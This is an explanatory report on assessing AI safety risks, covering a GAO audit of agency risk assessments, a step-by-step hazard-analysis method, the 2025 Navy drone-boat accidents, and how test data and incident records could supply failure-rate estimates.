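Most of the 17 assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one estimated likelihood. The other 16 therefore recommended measures such as testing, backup systems or kill switches without establishing which risks were largest.

The agencies complained that 90 days was too short, and most said that AI's uses were changing too quickly to list easily. They had also mostly followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that did not ask for likelihood, the level of risk, or a match between measures and risks, so it is hard to blame them for leaving these out.

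A new template issued in August 2024 called for specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and for measures matched to particular uses of AI. It also suggested using percentages or rankings, but GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed to fix this and planned to issue further guidance by 31 March 2025.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and a separate order in March began a review of infrastructure policy. DHS paused related work during the review. GAO still lists its recommendation as open, and as of February 2026 the expected completion date was 31 March 2027, two years late.

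The auditors' criteria require an assessment to contain an estimate but don't cover the estimate's quality. An agency could have met the fourth criterion by writing "20%" and "severe" beside every risk. Still, a rough estimate with reasons would have given other officials something to challenge.

### Hazard analysis, step by step

An engineer can look for dangerous interactions before anyone has data on how often they occur. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out a way to do this while a system is still being designed, when changes are cheap. ("Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point on the project's timeline.) It has five steps:

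1. Draw a diagram with a separate lane for each person and machine, showing what each one observes, decides and does.
2. Mark every point where one of them passes something to another, such as a warning or a command.
3. Ask which general kinds of failure could happen at each point.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

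For the third step, Larwood and colleagues suggest looking at each interaction through different "lenses". One is human intent, which asks whether people use the machine's output as its designer meant them to. The categories are use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Another is the machine's behaviour, which they divide into six questions:

- Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
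- Variability: does the same input always produce the same output?
- Stability: can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Uncertainty: does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually in conditions near or beyond the limits of the design?

One worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when an overloaded air traffic controller missed a chance for an earlier landing by an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In the example, a controller who repeatedly can't understand the AI's recommendations in time may start to ignore them (disuse) or follow them without understanding them (misuse).

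Tracing backwards from the failure, analysts find two possible causes. The AI may be working with unusual data at the edge of what it was designed for, or small changes in the data may keep changing its recommended order. Designers could add a warning for unusual conditions, and managers could watch for controllers who accept or reject almost everything. A later part of the system can also compensate for a failure. For example, a display could ignore tiny changes in the recommended order so that it does not flicker between two answers.

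The method's main limitation is that it can find failures only at interactions that somebody has drawn. It also leaves the tracing in the fifth step largely to the analyst, and Larwood and colleagues have not shown that it finds more hazards than existing methods. It produces no likelihoods, although an assessor can add them afterwards.

Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) examined AI in air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. The five Naval Postgraduate School students traced failures such as operators' distrust and faulty training data, then rated each as a low, moderate or high risk. Faulty data could lead to either a missed attack or an attack on someone harmless, so a single score for faulty data would not have distinguished between these accidents.

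### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents during US Navy tests off California show what such an analysis might look for. In one, on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies, when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called for help with the rescue, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The captain was unhurt.

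In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic.

*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside software that helped control them. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, which said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation comes from one anonymous source.

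The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* adds that in the June accident a person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Because people often make such mistakes, a hazard analysis would also examine why the command could start the engine while another boat was towing the vessel.

Larwood and colleagues did not study these accidents. Applying their steps to the published facts gives a table like this:

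| Accident | Interaction | Possible failure | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Operator sends a command to the towed boat | The boat starts its engine under tow | An engine lock that the towing crew controls |
| June | Towed boat reports its status to the captain | The captain gets no warning of the start | An alarm and a delay before the engine starts |
| July | Stalled boat reports its status to the other boat | The other boat keeps its course | Nearby boats stop when one stalls |
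| July | Test staff send orders to the moving boat | Staff busy with the repair order a stop too late | A person whose only job is to stop the test |

In the first row, an earlier cause might be that the command screen looks the same whether or not a boat is under tow. Another might be that the boat's software cannot detect the towline. The engine then starts, the boat surges and the support boat turns over in quick succession. The captain was in the most danger but apparently had no way to stop the engine, and so lacked what *Coactive Design* calls directability.

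The human intent lens does not fit this accident very well, because someone who sends a command by mistake is neither misusing the machine's advice nor ignoring it. Larwood and colleagues invite others to add lenses, and the June accident suggests one for slips, such as pressing the wrong button or sending a command to the wrong boat. The July accident suggests one for time. Staff may take only ten seconds to notice that something has stalled, but a boat at 30 knots covers about 150 metres in that time.

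This table is much easier to fill in after the accidents than before them. A fair test would give a system's design to analysts who had never heard of its accidents, have half of them use the new method and half an older one, and count how many of the real failures each group found.

### What tests and incident records could supply

A public accident investigation can provide much firmer evidence than an anonymous source. In August 2024, a small uncrewed research vessel belonging to a US government agency collided with a recreational boat on Lake Erie. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

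Only about a foot of the vessel's hull showed above the water, and other boats' radar was unlikely to detect it. The vessel could return to its assigned position when it drifted, but it could not recognise or avoid traffic. A remote pilot watched from shore, so officially there was a human on the loop, but the investigators judged the monitoring too passive for the conditions. They recommended testing such vessels against the kinds of traffic they will meet, and matching the monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself. An analyst could include all of these factors in a hazard diagram.

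Incident databases cover more cases in less depth. The AI Incident Database's entry for the June drone-boat accident rests on a single news report. Such a record shows that a failure is possible, but to estimate a failure rate, an assessor also needs to know the boats' total operating hours. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 of its boats by the time of the second accident. Two accidents would mean one every 2,500 hours if the boats had run for 5,000 hours in total, or one every 25,000 hours if they had run for 50,000.

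Even if the exact hours were known, two accidents would be too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of accidents in that time would run from about 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. Near misses would help narrow this range because they are more common than accidents.

The record should also include successful operations. *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew* (Kantor, 2026) describes how a Saronic drone boat helped rescue troops after their Apache helicopter went down. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy held its first live-fire exercise with the BlackSea boat a month later. A database of accidents would leave out both events unless something went wrong.

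Tests can supply numbers for failures too rare to appear in the records. Suppose that operators send an accidental start command once every 2,000 hours, that boats spend 5% of their time under tow, and that the fleet runs for 50,000 hours a year. Without an engine lock, the expected number of accidents is:

50,000 ÷ 2,000 × 0.05 = 1.25 a year

If tests show that the lock fails one time in a hundred, the expected number of accidents falls to 0.0125 a year, or one every 80 years. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are no more common during towing than at other times. They may be more common, since towing is an unusual task and the staff may be distracted.

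If a system completes n test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A major software update may mean starting the tests again. The tests also have to include the operators, because the machine's failure rate does not measure the share of its errors they will catch, which the earlier formula for team errors requires.

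A friendly team of hackers can measure how often an attack method succeeds against the defences, but the estimate of how often an enemy will try it has to come from intelligence because testing cannot measure that.

### Why some assessors give no number

Because so many figures are missing, some assessors think it is more honest to give none. A score of 4 looks the same on a chart whether it comes from fifty years of data or from a short meeting, and once it is in a spreadsheet, people tend to forget where it came from. A published list of exact vulnerabilities would also help an attacker choose a target. The British register averages the scores of some sensitive risks partly for this reason.

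The British government also thinks ordinary scoring suits AI badly. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can make many sudden emergencies more likely or more serious. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* examines such problems alongside the register, using scenarios and studies of how systems affect one another. When an MP asked whether the next register would cover AI escaping human control, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that the analysis already covered the challenges of AI.

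This makes sense for something as broad as AI's effect on society, which has no single date or death toll. It is less convincing for a specific failure, such as a drone boat that starts its engine under tow. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI affect the emergencies in the register, which requires someone to judge whether those emergencies have become more likely.

An official who turns down a safeguard without putting a number on the risk has still judged, in effect, that the danger is too small to justify the cost. A range would make that judgement visible without pretending to be precise. Suppose an engine lock costs $2,000 per boat, an accident costs $300,000, and the lock has between a 1% and 20% chance of preventing one over the boat's life. The expected saving is between $3,000 and $60,000, so the lock is worth buying even at the low end. If the lock cost $10,000,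 it would pay for itself only if the chance were above about 3%, and the Navy would have a good reason to find out how many hours its boats had run.
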